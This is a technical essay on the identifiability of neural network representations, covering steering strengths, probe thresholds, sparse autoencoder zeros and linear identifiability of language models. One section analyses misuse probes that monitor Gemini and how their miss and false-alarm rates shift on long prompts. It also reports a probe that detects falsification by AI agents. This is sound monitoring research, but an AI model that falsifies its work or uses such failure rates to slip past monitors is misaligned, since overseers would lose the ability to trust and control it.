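The researcher next chooses, say, five strengths of each vector, within the range where the text stays coherent, and measures the outcome for all 25 combinations on the same prompts. The first check is that raising α moves the outcome in the same direction at every β, and likewise for raising β at every α. If one vector reverses the effect of the other, no rescaling can make the effects additive. The second check is double cancellation, which applies to three-by-three tables. There are ten ways to choose three of the five rows and ten ways to choose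 three of the five columns, so there are 100 tables to check. The on-off combinations of Ma and colleagues can't be used for this check because it needs three strengths of each vector.

Sampled text is noisy, so some near-ties will come out in the wrong order even if the true effects add. Rejecting additivity therefore requires more violations than sampling error would produce. The two vectors should also differ in direction, because adding the same vector twice at one layer makes the outcome depend only on α + β. If the outcome rises with that sum, the table passes automatically.

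If the table passes, the researcher can use matching strengths to measure the first vector's contribution in equal steps. The researcher picks a small strength of the second vector, finds the strength of the first that has the same effect, and then finds each further increase in the first that adds that effect again. If the steps end at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the contribution is proportional to the strength, but if they end at 1, 2 and 5, it isn't.

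A parametric model can do the same job if it fits the data. Psychologists use the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes the psychologist Hubert Brogden's 1977 argument that data which fit this model satisfy the cancellation condition, so that people and questions share "an interval scale with a common unit". The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas has a similar form, with one term for steering strength and another for the number of examples. Where the formula holds, we can use it to calculate how many examples have the same effect as one unit of steering strength.

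Such a test gives a unit for the vector's contribution to the chosen outcome, not for the latent variable. Replacing z by z³ leaves every cell of the table unchanged, just as it did each ball's part of the picture. Measuring a different outcome, such as how often a text avoids contractions, could give the same strengths a different spacing. If several outcomes gave the same spacing, a researcher would have a better reason to treat it as the scale of formality, though that would still be an assumption.

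## Saying that a feature is active above a threshold

Calling a feature active above a threshold divides inputs into two groups without implying anything about distances within either group. Elementwise identification is enough to justify this division, because a coordinate map φ moves the threshold along with the values. It isn't enough to justify choosing the threshold from the code's numerical values, for example by setting it at zero or half the maximum.

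### Thresholds, percentiles and ranks

As with linear probes, if a latent variable ranges over an interval, a threshold at t on the variable becomes a threshold at φ(t) on the code, with the two sides swapped if φ is decreasing. In the running example, z is uniform on [0, 1] and c = z³, so z > 0.9 becomes c > 0.729, and both select the highest 10% of balls.

We don't know φ, so we can't compute φ(t) from t, but we can often use a percentile to find the threshold. As with steering, every increasing φ preserves percentiles, so "the top 10% of inputs" picks out the same inputs in z and c. A decreasing φ reverses the order, so an input that ranks 40th of 1,000 in z ranks 961st in c. But percentiles depend on which inputs we collect. The 90th percentile of height is 0.9 across all the photographs, but 0.95 if we keep only those with the ball in the upper half.

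Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positive cases detected against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Suppose the positive cases have z = 0.5 and 0.9, and the negative ones 0.2 and 0.8. The positive case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Cubing every score doesn't change it. The code 1 − z reverses every comparison and gives 0.25.

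### Cutoffs that depend on the code's scale

The rule "above half the maximum" selects 50% of the photographs when applied to z but only 20.6% when applied to c, because c exceeds 0.5 only when z exceeds ∛0.5 = 0.794. The rule "more than two standard deviations above the mean" selects no photographs when applied to z, because the cutoff of 1.08 is above the maximum of 1, but it selects 6.5% when applied to c.

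Zero is no better than any other cutoff. Elementwise identification allows the code z³ − 0.125 as well as z³, and the shifted code is negative for every ball in the lower half of the picture. A different shift would move the sign change to a different height. Whether a feature is "twice as active" in one picture as in another also depends on the choice of code, because φ need not preserve ratios.

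Using a single cutoff for many features assumes that they share a scale. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are both uniform on [0, 1], with codes c₁ = z₁³ and c₂ = ∛z₂. A cutoff of 0.5 makes the first feature active on 20.6% of inputs and the second on 87.5%. If an input has z₁ = z₂ = 0.7, the codes are 0.34 and 0.89, so only the second feature counts as active. Elementwise identification therefore isn't enough to count active features or compare the sizes of two features' activations. Comparing one feature across two models has the same problem, because one model may learn z³ and the other ∛z. If we know whether each map is increasing or decreasing, we can compare percentiles instead, as long as we run both models on the same inputs.

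### A probe threshold in practice

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now monitoring Gemini models for misuse. Each probe computes a score from the model's activations on a prompt and flags the prompt as a likely request for help with a cyberattack if the score exceeds a threshold τ. They chose τ to minimise a weighted average of error rates on labelled validation prompts, weighting the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

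Applying an increasing transformation to both the score and τ would leave the same prompts flagged, so the probe's error rates don't depend on the score's scale. The calibration estimates how often the probe errs on prompts like those in the validation set. It doesn't show that a prompt with twice the score is twice as dangerous, or that harmful intent begins at τ. Changing the relative weights of false positives and false negatives could move τ even if the prompts and the model stayed the same.

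The calibration also doesn't guarantee the same error rates on other kinds of prompt. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on much longer ones, many with over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
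| Sum of the highest scores from 20 scoring functions | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request, while taking the highest score gives harmless text more chances to exceed τ. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that if each step of a task has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent steps have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

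Gao also explains how many safe examples a percentile threshold needs. Suppose we want at most 5% false alarms and set the threshold at the highest score among m safe examples. The false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all m examples fall below the true 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. For that probability to be below 5%, m must be at least 59. The calculation uses only ranks, so it holds under any increasing φ, but it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7–20.0%.

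A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict threshold, even though neither measure depends on the scale. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe detected 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it wrongly flagged 1%.

### Two peaks don't make an on/off concept

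A histogram of a feature's values may have two tall peaks with little between them, which makes it tempting to conclude that the concept is either on or off. But a smooth φ can produce this shape from a latent variable with no peaks at all. The densities of z and c are related by

p_c(φ(z)) = p_z(z) / |φ'(z)|,

so the code's density is high where φ is nearly flat and crowds many values of z together.

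For example, let z be the height of a ball, uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. Let the code φ(z) rise from 0 to 0.1 as z goes from 0 to 0.45, from 0.1 to 0.9 as z goes from 0.45 to 0.55, and from 0.9 to 1 as z goes from 0.55 to 1. Each piece is a straight line, with slightly rounded corners where the pieces meet. About 45% of the codes are then below 0.1, about 45% are above 0.9, and about 10% are in between. The histogram of the codes looks like that of an on/off switch, although every height is equally common.

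Probe outputs can gain two peaks in the same way. Suppose a probe's log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, which has a single peak. When they are converted to probabilities, about a third are below 0.1 and another third are above 0.9.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use the same formula to argue against detectors that flag an input as unusual when its density is low. They show that an invertible map can flatten a two-peaked density, and that a suitable map can give each point any chosen density. In the cube example, the code's density is 33 when the height is 0.1 and 0.41 when it is 0.9. Such a detector would therefore flag high balls as unusual, even though they are as common as low ones.

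An empty gap is better evidence than a dip between peaks. A continuous φ maps an interval to an interval, so if no possible input has a code between 0.1 and 0.9, the latent variable has a gap too. But we can't distinguish an empty gap from a very sparse region using a finite sample. In the example, making the middle section of φ steeper could leave only one input in a million between the peaks.

### An exact off state

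Some variables have a *point mass*, an exact value that they take with positive probability. For example, daily rainfall is exactly zero on dry days and varies continuously on wet ones. If 60% of days are dry, then 60% of days have the code φ(0), and because φ is invertible, no wet day has that code. We can therefore recognise the dry days from the repeated value, even though φ(0) may be an arbitrary number such as 7 and wet days may have codes above or below it.

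Conversely, if an invertible code has a point mass, so does the latent variable. A point mass can therefore support an on/off claim, which a two-peaked histogram can't. We still need a label to show that the repeated value means "absent", because a variable can also have a point mass at its maximum, as when a gauge is often full. The identification result must also allow point masses. The theorem with auxiliary variables described earlier assumes smooth densities, so it doesn't cover rainfall.

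### Zeros in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders produce many exact zeros, and researchers usually call a feature active when its value is above zero. The encoder can create these zeros, so they don't necessarily reflect a point mass in the latent variable. It first computes a *pre-activation* for each feature, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. A nonlinear function then sets many of these pre-activations to zero. ReLU does this to every negative number, JumpReLU to every number up to a cutoff, and top-k to all but the k largest.

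*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that each of these functions solves an optimisation problem that balances staying close to the pre-activation against a penalty for non-zero values. Suppose the function minimises half the squared error plus a penalty of 0.5 for any non-zero output. If the pre-activation is 0.8, keeping it gives a total of 0.5 and replacing it with zero gives 0.32, so the output is zero. If it is 1.2, replacing it with zero gives 0.72, so the output stays at 1.2. The cutoff is 1, and raising the penalty to 2 would raise the cutoff to 2.

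If the pre-activation is uniform between 0 and 3, a cutoff of 1 sets a third of the outputs to exactly zero, and a cutoff of 2 sets two thirds to zero. The latent variable need not have an off state in either case. The encoder isn't invertible, because it maps many pre-activations to the same output, so we can't infer a point mass in the latent variable from a point mass in the output. On a related point, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes each nonlinearity as a projection onto a particular set and argues that the choice of set builds in assumptions about the data.

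The person who trains the autoencoder also decides how many features are active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of this choice on artificial data with five features, each active 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. An autoencoder trained to use two features per input recovered all five. One trained to use 1.8 mixed part of one feature into the other four, although it started from the correct solution. In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active on average. When the autoencoder could use only five per input, the learned mixtures had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true features, so training favoured the mixtures.

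BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder, has a single cutoff for all its features after training. Feature directions are usually scaled to length 1, so activations share a unit, the length of the vector that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Equal activations still needn't represent equal amounts of two concepts.

Even when the true features are exactly zero when off, the encoder's zeros may not match theirs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial dataset with 16,384 features, each zero on most inputs. The features' directions overlap, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. If a feature is off but its neighbour is active at 4.5, a typical value, the neighbour adds about 0.7 to the reading along the off feature's direction. An off feature can therefore have a range of pre-activations, which the cutoff has to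 separate from real activity. None of the autoencoders they tested performed perfectly, and allowing more active features traded precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true activity detected).

A feature can also be zero when its concept is clearly present. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes *feature absorption*, in which an autoencoder may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India". The second looks like an Asia feature but is zero on text about India. Training rewards this because representing such text with one feature instead of two makes the code sparser.

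In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked for vanishing features by adding adjectives to a noun, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". In 200 such series, with up to five adjectives each, many of the noun's features became inactive, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues then sorted the lost features by pre-activation. A strongly negative value suggests that the new context suppresses the feature, while a value near zero suggests only a weak match. A feature whose pre-activation falls from 0.02 to −0.02 has changed very little, although its label changes from active to inactive.

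Top-k autoencoders can't pass this test, as Bolik and colleagues note, because turning on a new feature forces another one off. Suppose k = 2 and the pre-activations are 3, 2 and 1. If an adjective raises the third to 2.5, the second feature drops to zero although its own pre-activation is still 2. The second feature's activation therefore depends on the other pre-activations, so it can't be a function of one latent variable alone.

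### Thresholds marked by jumps in the density

So far, the researcher has had to supply the threshold, but sometimes a jump in the data's density can provide one. Suppose a photographer takes three times as many pictures of balls in the upper half as in the lower half, with heights z spread evenly within each half. The density of z is then 0.5 below z = 0.5 and 1.5 above it. After cubing, the density is 0.67 just below c = 0.125 and 2 just above it. Cubing divides both densities by the slope of z³ at z = 0.5, which is 0.75, so the jump remains and the upper density is still three times the lower one.

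Any smooth φ with a smooth inverse, called a *diffeomorphism*, preserves jumps in a density in this way. It can add or remove peaks, but not jumps. The smoothness is essential because a map with a sharp corner changes slope abruptly and can create a jump, which is why the two-peaked example needed rounded corners.

Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, extend the idea to several latent variables. They call a jump at z₁ = τ *independent* if it occurs there whatever the values of the other variables. In a plot of z₁ against z₂, independent jumps form straight lines parallel to the axes, and together these lines divide the plane into a grid of cells. Their theorem assumes that:

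- the decoder is a diffeomorphism, and the set of possible latent vectors is path-connected;
- each variable has at least one independent jump, and the density has no other jumps;
- each jump boundary is connected and splits the space of possible latent vectors in two;
- the grid has a *backbone*, meaning one boundary per variable, all meeting at a single point, with each crossing every boundary that belongs to another variable.

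The variables may depend on one another, and the method needs no labels or auxiliary variable. Under these assumptions, any smooth invertible code whose density jumps form an axis-aligned grid has the same cells as the latent variables, except that the axes may be reordered or reversed.

The proof depends on how the unknown map from latent variables to code acts on the boundaries. The map sends jumps to jumps, so it sends the grid onto the new grid. It also preserves which boundaries cross, so we can group together those that belong to the same variable. Within each group, the region below one boundary lies inside the region below the next. The map preserves this nesting, so the boundaries keep their order or reverse it.

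Without jumps in the density, even complete knowledge of the latent distribution would not identify the cells. If the density is a smooth hill, for example, we can slide points along its contour lines, at speeds that keep the density unchanged, and carry some of them across any chosen threshold. Rotating a Gaussian cloud, as in the earlier counterexample, is a special case. A jump prevents this because contour lines can't cross it.

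The theorem supports the claim that two inputs are on opposite sides of a boundary, but it does not guarantee the order of inputs within a cell, where the code may still mix the variables. A boundary also does not have to match a meaningful category. In the photography example, the jump at 0.5 reflects how the photographer chose the pictures, and another collection might have a jump at 0.3 or none at all.

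Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that physical equilibria can produce such jumps. For example, people are usually standing or lying down and seldom at 45 degrees. They found grid-like patterns of steep density changes in data on exoplanets and on human movement. This is encouraging, but density estimates from finite data show steep slopes rather than true jumps, and a diffeomorphism can flatten a steep slope. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect that steep slopes would be enough if the decoder could stretch only by a limited amount, but they leave this for future work.

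The paper's own experiment used a linear decoder and 50,000 points on a four-by-four grid, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two variables. The method estimated the density of the code and turned the directions of steepest change towards the axes. It recovered the grid, while linear ICA returned a rotated and skewed version.

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cliff, a training method for nonlinear decoders that combines three terms. The first favors densities whose changes are concentrated in a few steep places along each coordinate. The second, applied to pairs of coordinates, favors keeping those places fixed when the other coordinate changes. The third keeps each coordinate's distribution close to uniform, so that the values don't collapse to a point.

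They compared Cliff with methods that encourage the latent variables to take every combination of their individually possible values, and with two other baselines. All scores are out of 100.

| Data and score | Cliff | All combinations possible | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic variables, correlation | 94.1 | 91.6 | |
| Positions of two balls, rank correlation | 71.1 | 60.5 | 37.8 (additive decoder) |
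| Images of 3D shapes, separation of factors | 80.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 (β-VAE, a standard autoencoder) |

The additive decoder did badly because the balls sometimes overlapped, which it can't model. Cliff's lead of 10.6 points over the closest method on the ball images is less than twice its standard error of about 6.3, so it could be due to chance. The training settings for the 3D shapes were chosen using the separation score, which requires the true factors, so that result isn't fully unsupervised. In the synthetic test, the best settings gave the first term a weight of zero, so the test doesn't measure what that term contributes.

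Barin Pacela and colleagues take the 3D-shapes scores as a hint that some freedom remains within the cells, as the theory predicts. None of the three scores tests the theorem's guarantee directly. A more direct test would be to find the jumps in the learned code, use them to assign each input to a cell, and count how often that cell matches the true one.

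## When training to predict fixes representations up to a linear map

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which gives a different guarantee from elementwise identification. If two models make exactly the same predictions and have a varied enough vocabulary, a single invertible matrix maps the final activations of one to those of the other. This matrix keeps straight lines straight, but it can mix coordinates and stretch some directions more than others.

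### Two models with equal predictions

The theorem is about models with two parts. A function f turns a context x (the text so far) into a vector of d numbers, and a function g gives each token y a vector of the same size. In a transformer, f(x) is the activation at the last position after the final layer and its normalisation, and g(y) is the token's row in the output matrix, known as the *unembedding* matrix. The token's logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y), so its probability under the softmax is

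p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Suppose a second model, with functions f̃ and g̃, gives every token the same probability in every context. Choose a reference token y₀ and divide the probability of y by the probability of y₀. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)).

Now choose d other tokens. Write their differences from y₀ in the first model as the rows of a matrix D, and the same tokens' differences in the second model as the rows of D̃. The d equations become D f(x) = D̃ f̃(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

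f(x) = M f̃(x), where M = D⁻¹D̃.

Neither D nor D̃ depends on x, so the same M works for every context.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma published this proof in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). It requires that some d + 1 tokens give invertible matrices in both models, which they call the *diversity condition*. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens, so it has plenty of tokens to choose from. An image classifier with 512 coordinates and ten classes has too few classes to meet the condition.

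If the vectors f̃(x) span the whole space, substituting f = M f̃ into the equation for log-ratios gives g(y) − g(y₀) = M⁻ᵀ(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)) for the token vectors, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. Conversely, replacing f by Mf and g by M⁻ᵀg in any model, for any invertible M, leaves every dot product unchanged, so predictions alone cannot determine the representations any further. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) also states that next-token prediction identifies f at best up to an invertible linear map, rather than up to a rotation.

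The idea of comparing log-ratios came from nonlinear ICA. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner showed in 2018 that certain classifiers recover the true latent variables up to an affine map, under stronger assumptions about the data. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a similar result for energy-based models. At about the same time, Roeder and colleagues extended the idea to language models such as GPT-2 and BERT.

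Roeder and colleagues also checked how closely trained networks follow the theorem. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate best and gives 1 if the sets are linearly related. Pairs of image networks became more alike as the researchers increased the training data or the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much higher correlations at the final layer than at three earlier ones. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this comparison, because the four models differ in width and don't make equal predictions, but the result suggests that final layers can be close to linearly related even when the assumptions fail.

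### What the matrix preserves

Suppose model B's final activations are M times model A's, where M = diag(1, 10) multiplies the second coordinate by 10. Model B's token vectors are model A's with the second coordinate divided by 10, so both models make the same predictions. In many transformers, we could make this change by hand if we multiplied one learned gain in the final normalisation by 10 and divided the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 10.

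| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| v | (−1, 1) | (−1, 10) |
| u + v | (0, 2) | (0, 20) |
| 2u | (2, 2) | (2, 20) |
| Cosine between u and v | 0 | 0.98 |

The cosine in model B is (−1 + 100)/(1 + 100) = 99/101, so two directions at right angles in one model are almost parallel in another model that produces exactly the same text. If u and v are differences between token vectors instead, they become (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.98. A researcher who takes a cosine of 0 as evidence that two concepts are unrelated is relying on a quantity that the predictions don't determine. As with the objection from fixed activations, the cosine is still a fact about the particular network.

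Linear probes carry over between the two models. If the probe 3f₁ + 2f₂ predicts a concept in model A, then 3f₁ + 0.2f₂ gives the same output for every context in model B. The best R² and accuracy a linear probe can reach are therefore equal in the two models, for one variable or a weighted sum of several.

However, the usual ways of finding a probe may not find equivalent probes in the two models. Many regressions penalise squared weights, and the penalty on the second weight is 4 in model A but 0.04 in model B. Some researchers instead score each activation by its dot product with the difference between two group averages. If that difference is (1, 1) in model A, the score is f₁ + f₂, and the activation (2, 0) scores higher than (0, 1). In model B, the difference is (1, 10) and the activations are (2, 0) and (0, 10), so the first scores 2 and the second scores 100.

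The linear map M preserves sums, because M(u + v) = Mu + Mv. So if the difference between two activations equals the difference between two others, the corresponding differences are also equal in every model with equal predictions and diverse tokens. Elementwise identification doesn't guarantee this, as the example of cubed heights showed.

Ratios between strengths of the same steering vector also carry over from model A to model B. Adding αv to model A's final activation changes the log-odds of token y against y₀ by αv·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Adding αMv in model B has the same effect, so doubling α doubles the change in log-odds in both models.

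Strengths of different vectors aren't comparable in this way. Suppose researchers rescale every steering vector to length 1 before choosing α. In model A, (1, 0) and (0, 1) already have length 1. Their counterparts in model B are (1, 0) and (0, 10), so rescaling divides the second vector's effect by 10. Model B then needs ten times the α to get the same effect as model A for the same concept.

M also need not preserve individual coordinates. If it sends (a, b) to (a + b, a − b), a coordinate that responds only to French text in one model corresponds to a combination of two coordinates in the other. Principal components can change as well. Suppose model A's coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, and M multiplies the second coordinate by 10. The first principal component is the first axis in model A but the second axis in model B, where the variances are 4 and 100. Recovering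 individual coordinates requires further assumptions, which the next section covers.

### Directions that don't affect predictions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of coordinates. In its example of what can go wrong, there are only three tokens, with vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences from the first token are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the second coordinate of f(x) affects the predictions. Adding a wavy function of the context to the first coordinate changes no probability, but no matrix can undo it.

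A direction can also be lost if the activations don't vary along it across contexts. For example, if the activations vary only in coordinates 1 and 2 and the token differences vary only in coordinates 1 and 3, their dot product depends only on coordinate 1.

Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions that affect the predictions the model's *effective complexity*. It is 1 in both examples, although the vectors have two coordinates in one and three in the other. Effective complexity is the rank, or number of linearly independent rows, of a table with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the log-odds of that token against y₀ in each cell. Models with equal predictions have the same table, so they have the same effective complexity.

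Their theorem states that two models make equal predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that affect the predictions, and a matching map relates the corresponding parts of their token vectors. The remaining parts can differ in any way. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can therefore predict tokens perfectly while its activations vary freely in directions that the unembedding ignores, so a good prediction score does not guarantee how the model will behave when it continues from those activations instead of from tokens.

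#### Why probes hold in all models or none

Suppose a text s is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", and the model answers yes or no. Marconato and colleagues say that a model can be linearly probed for this question if a linear function of f(s), computed before the question appears, gives the log-odds of its later answer:

w·f(s) + b = log p(yes | s, question) − log p(no | s, question).

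The right-hand side depends only on predictions, so it is the same in every equivalent model. If the tokens are diverse, we can rewrite the left-hand side as (Mᵀw)·f̃(s) + b, which is a linear probe on the second model. Therefore, either all the equivalent models have such a probe or none do.

Without diversity, w might read a direction that has no effect on the next token after s. Another model could distort that direction, and the probe would fail on that model. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the probe to use only the part of f(s) that affects predictions.

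This definition concerns the model's own answers, not whether the text is actually in English. When the tokens are diverse, the same substitution also works for labels supplied by people, because the source of the right-hand side doesn't matter.

#### Why vectors stay parallel only in part of the space

Researchers have long observed that differences between word vectors in language models can be parallel. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest", for example, may be parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such differences are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log-odds for one pair are a constant multiple of the log-odds for the other in every context. Equivalent models share this property because it depends only on their predictions.

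Outside that part, the differences can take any value. Suppose the third coordinate of f(x) is zero for every context, and the two differences are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0). Another model could have differences (1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, −7) and make the same predictions, but the cosine between them would be −0.55 instead of 1.

Researchers nevertheless keep seeing parallel vectors when they plot the first principal components of real models. If the irrelevant parts of the vectors varied a lot, they would dominate those components and hide the pattern, so Marconato and colleagues conclude that these parts are probably small in practice. This could be because the models happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or because the architecture or training algorithm favours solutions with small irrelevant parts. The theorem doesn't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't fully explain why the pattern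 is so common.

### Nearly equal predictions

Trained models never make exactly the same predictions. They also can't match the distribution of real text exactly, as Marconato and colleagues note, because a softmax gives every sequence nonzero probability and many sequences never occur. So it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply a nearly linear relation between the models' representations.

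Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that two models can have similar output distributions without having similar representations. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' token probabilities, weighted by each token's probability under the first model, so improbable tokens contribute little to it. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.01%, and another gives them 99.9%, 0.01% and 0.09%. The KL divergence is only 0.0018, but the log-odds of the second token against the third are 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other. The proof of linear identification uses such log-odds to recover f(x), and it gives rare tokens no less weight than common ones.

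Their construction uses the same weakness. In each model, the activations form one cluster per label, near that label's vector. In the second model, the clusters and label vectors are deliberately arranged so that no linear map relates the two models' activations. Making the label vectors longer pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 in both models, so the predictions converge while the activations stay fixed. In a numerical example, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations, which would be 1 for a linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

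The same argument applies to training loss if each input has one correct label. Two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score even if no linear map relates their activations.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each network's final activation consisted of only two numbers. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

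This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply linearly related activations. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between these two networks' predictions was about 1.1, higher than anywhere in the numerical example. Two coordinates are also very few for ten categories, and a language model with thousands of coordinates has much more room to arrange its clusters.

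They then define a stricter distance, which compares rescaled log-probabilities for each label and input and takes the largest disagreement. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of coordinates. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so ε must be below 1/(2d), or about 0.00012 for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be informative even with two coordinates.

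Their experiments with artificial data were more encouraging. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane by angle, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer to one another under the stricter distance, and their representations were more similar.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), proves a related bound using the distance between the models' logits. It also shows that a small KL divergence is enough if no probability falls below a fixed minimum. This condition rules out the problem in the three-token example, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the minimum can be at most 0.00002, so the guarantee is likely to be weak for language models.

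### Agreement between models and agreement with the world

The linear theorem compares two models, but it doesn't show that either model's activations match the latent variables behind the text. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of result. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if every successful training run produces the same one, up to a simple class of maps. It is *structurally identifiable* if every successful run recovers a particular latent variable of the process that generated the data, again up to a simple class of maps.

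Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since runs that all recover the same variable must agree with one another. The converse is false. Suppose every training run stores the cube of a ball's height, multiplied by a constant that differs between runs. Any two runs are then linearly related, even though none of them is linear in height. Roeder and colleagues' theorem is a statistical result, while elementwise identification of latent variables is structural.

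The linear theorem also covers only the final activation, whereas most of the steering experiments described earlier changed activations in middle layers. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to such layers. They assume that the network's outputs are identifiable and that the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two training runs then have activations that agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

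ε = C √(2L + L²),

where C doesn't depend on L. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. The bound loosens quickly after that. The square root is already 0.46 when L is 0.1, and 1.73 when the later layers can double a distance.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although common regularisation methods push networks towards it. It seems hard for language models to meet, because a layer that discards information about the context greatly shrinks some distances.

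They also measured how closely pairs of models trained separately on the same data agreed. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best linear map left an average error of 0.131 times the diameter of the space the activations occupy. The best rotation left 0.150, and reordering the coordinates alone left 0.219. Two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, agreed much more closely, with an error of 0.036 under the best linear map.

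The language model results support an approximate linear relation between runs, with a sizeable remaining error. Allowing every possible linear map removed only about 40% of the error left after reordering the coordinates, whereas the theorem for exactly equal predictions implies zero error. Nelson and colleagues describe the alignment as excellent, which seems generous.

### Log-probabilities of concepts

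To connect a language model's activations with the world, we need assumptions about where text comes from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete hidden concepts, such as topic, language and tone, generates both the context x and the next token y. Once we know the concepts, x tells us nothing more about y. Let c stand for a complete assignment of values to all the concepts. Then for every c,

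p(y | x) p(c | x, y) = p(y | c) p(c | x),

because both sides are the probability of y and c together, given x. Take logarithms and average over all c, weighting each by p(c | y):

log p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b(y) − h(x, y).

Here b(y) is the average of log p(y | c), which depends only on the token, and h(x, y) is the average of log p(c | x, y). Subtract the same equation for the reference token y₀. The left-hand side becomes f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), and the first term on the right becomes a weighted sum of the numbers log p(c | x), with weights p(c | y) − p(c | y₀) that don't depend on the context. With d diverse tokens, we can invert D as before and obtain

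f(x) = A [log p(c | x)] + b − remainder,

where the square brackets hold one log-probability for each possible assignment c, and A and b are constant. If the remainder is negligible, the final activation is a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts, given the context.

The remainder comes from h(x, y), and Liu and colleagues need three conditions to make it vanish. The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. Learning the next token without the context must barely change the concepts' probabilities. Given the context, replacing one of the chosen tokens with another must barely change the log-probability of any assignment.

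The second condition requires the differences p(c | y) − p(c | y₀) to be small, but A is built from these same differences. Shrinking them shrinks both the remainder and the term that the theorem keeps, and the theorem doesn't show that the kept term stays large relative to the remainder.

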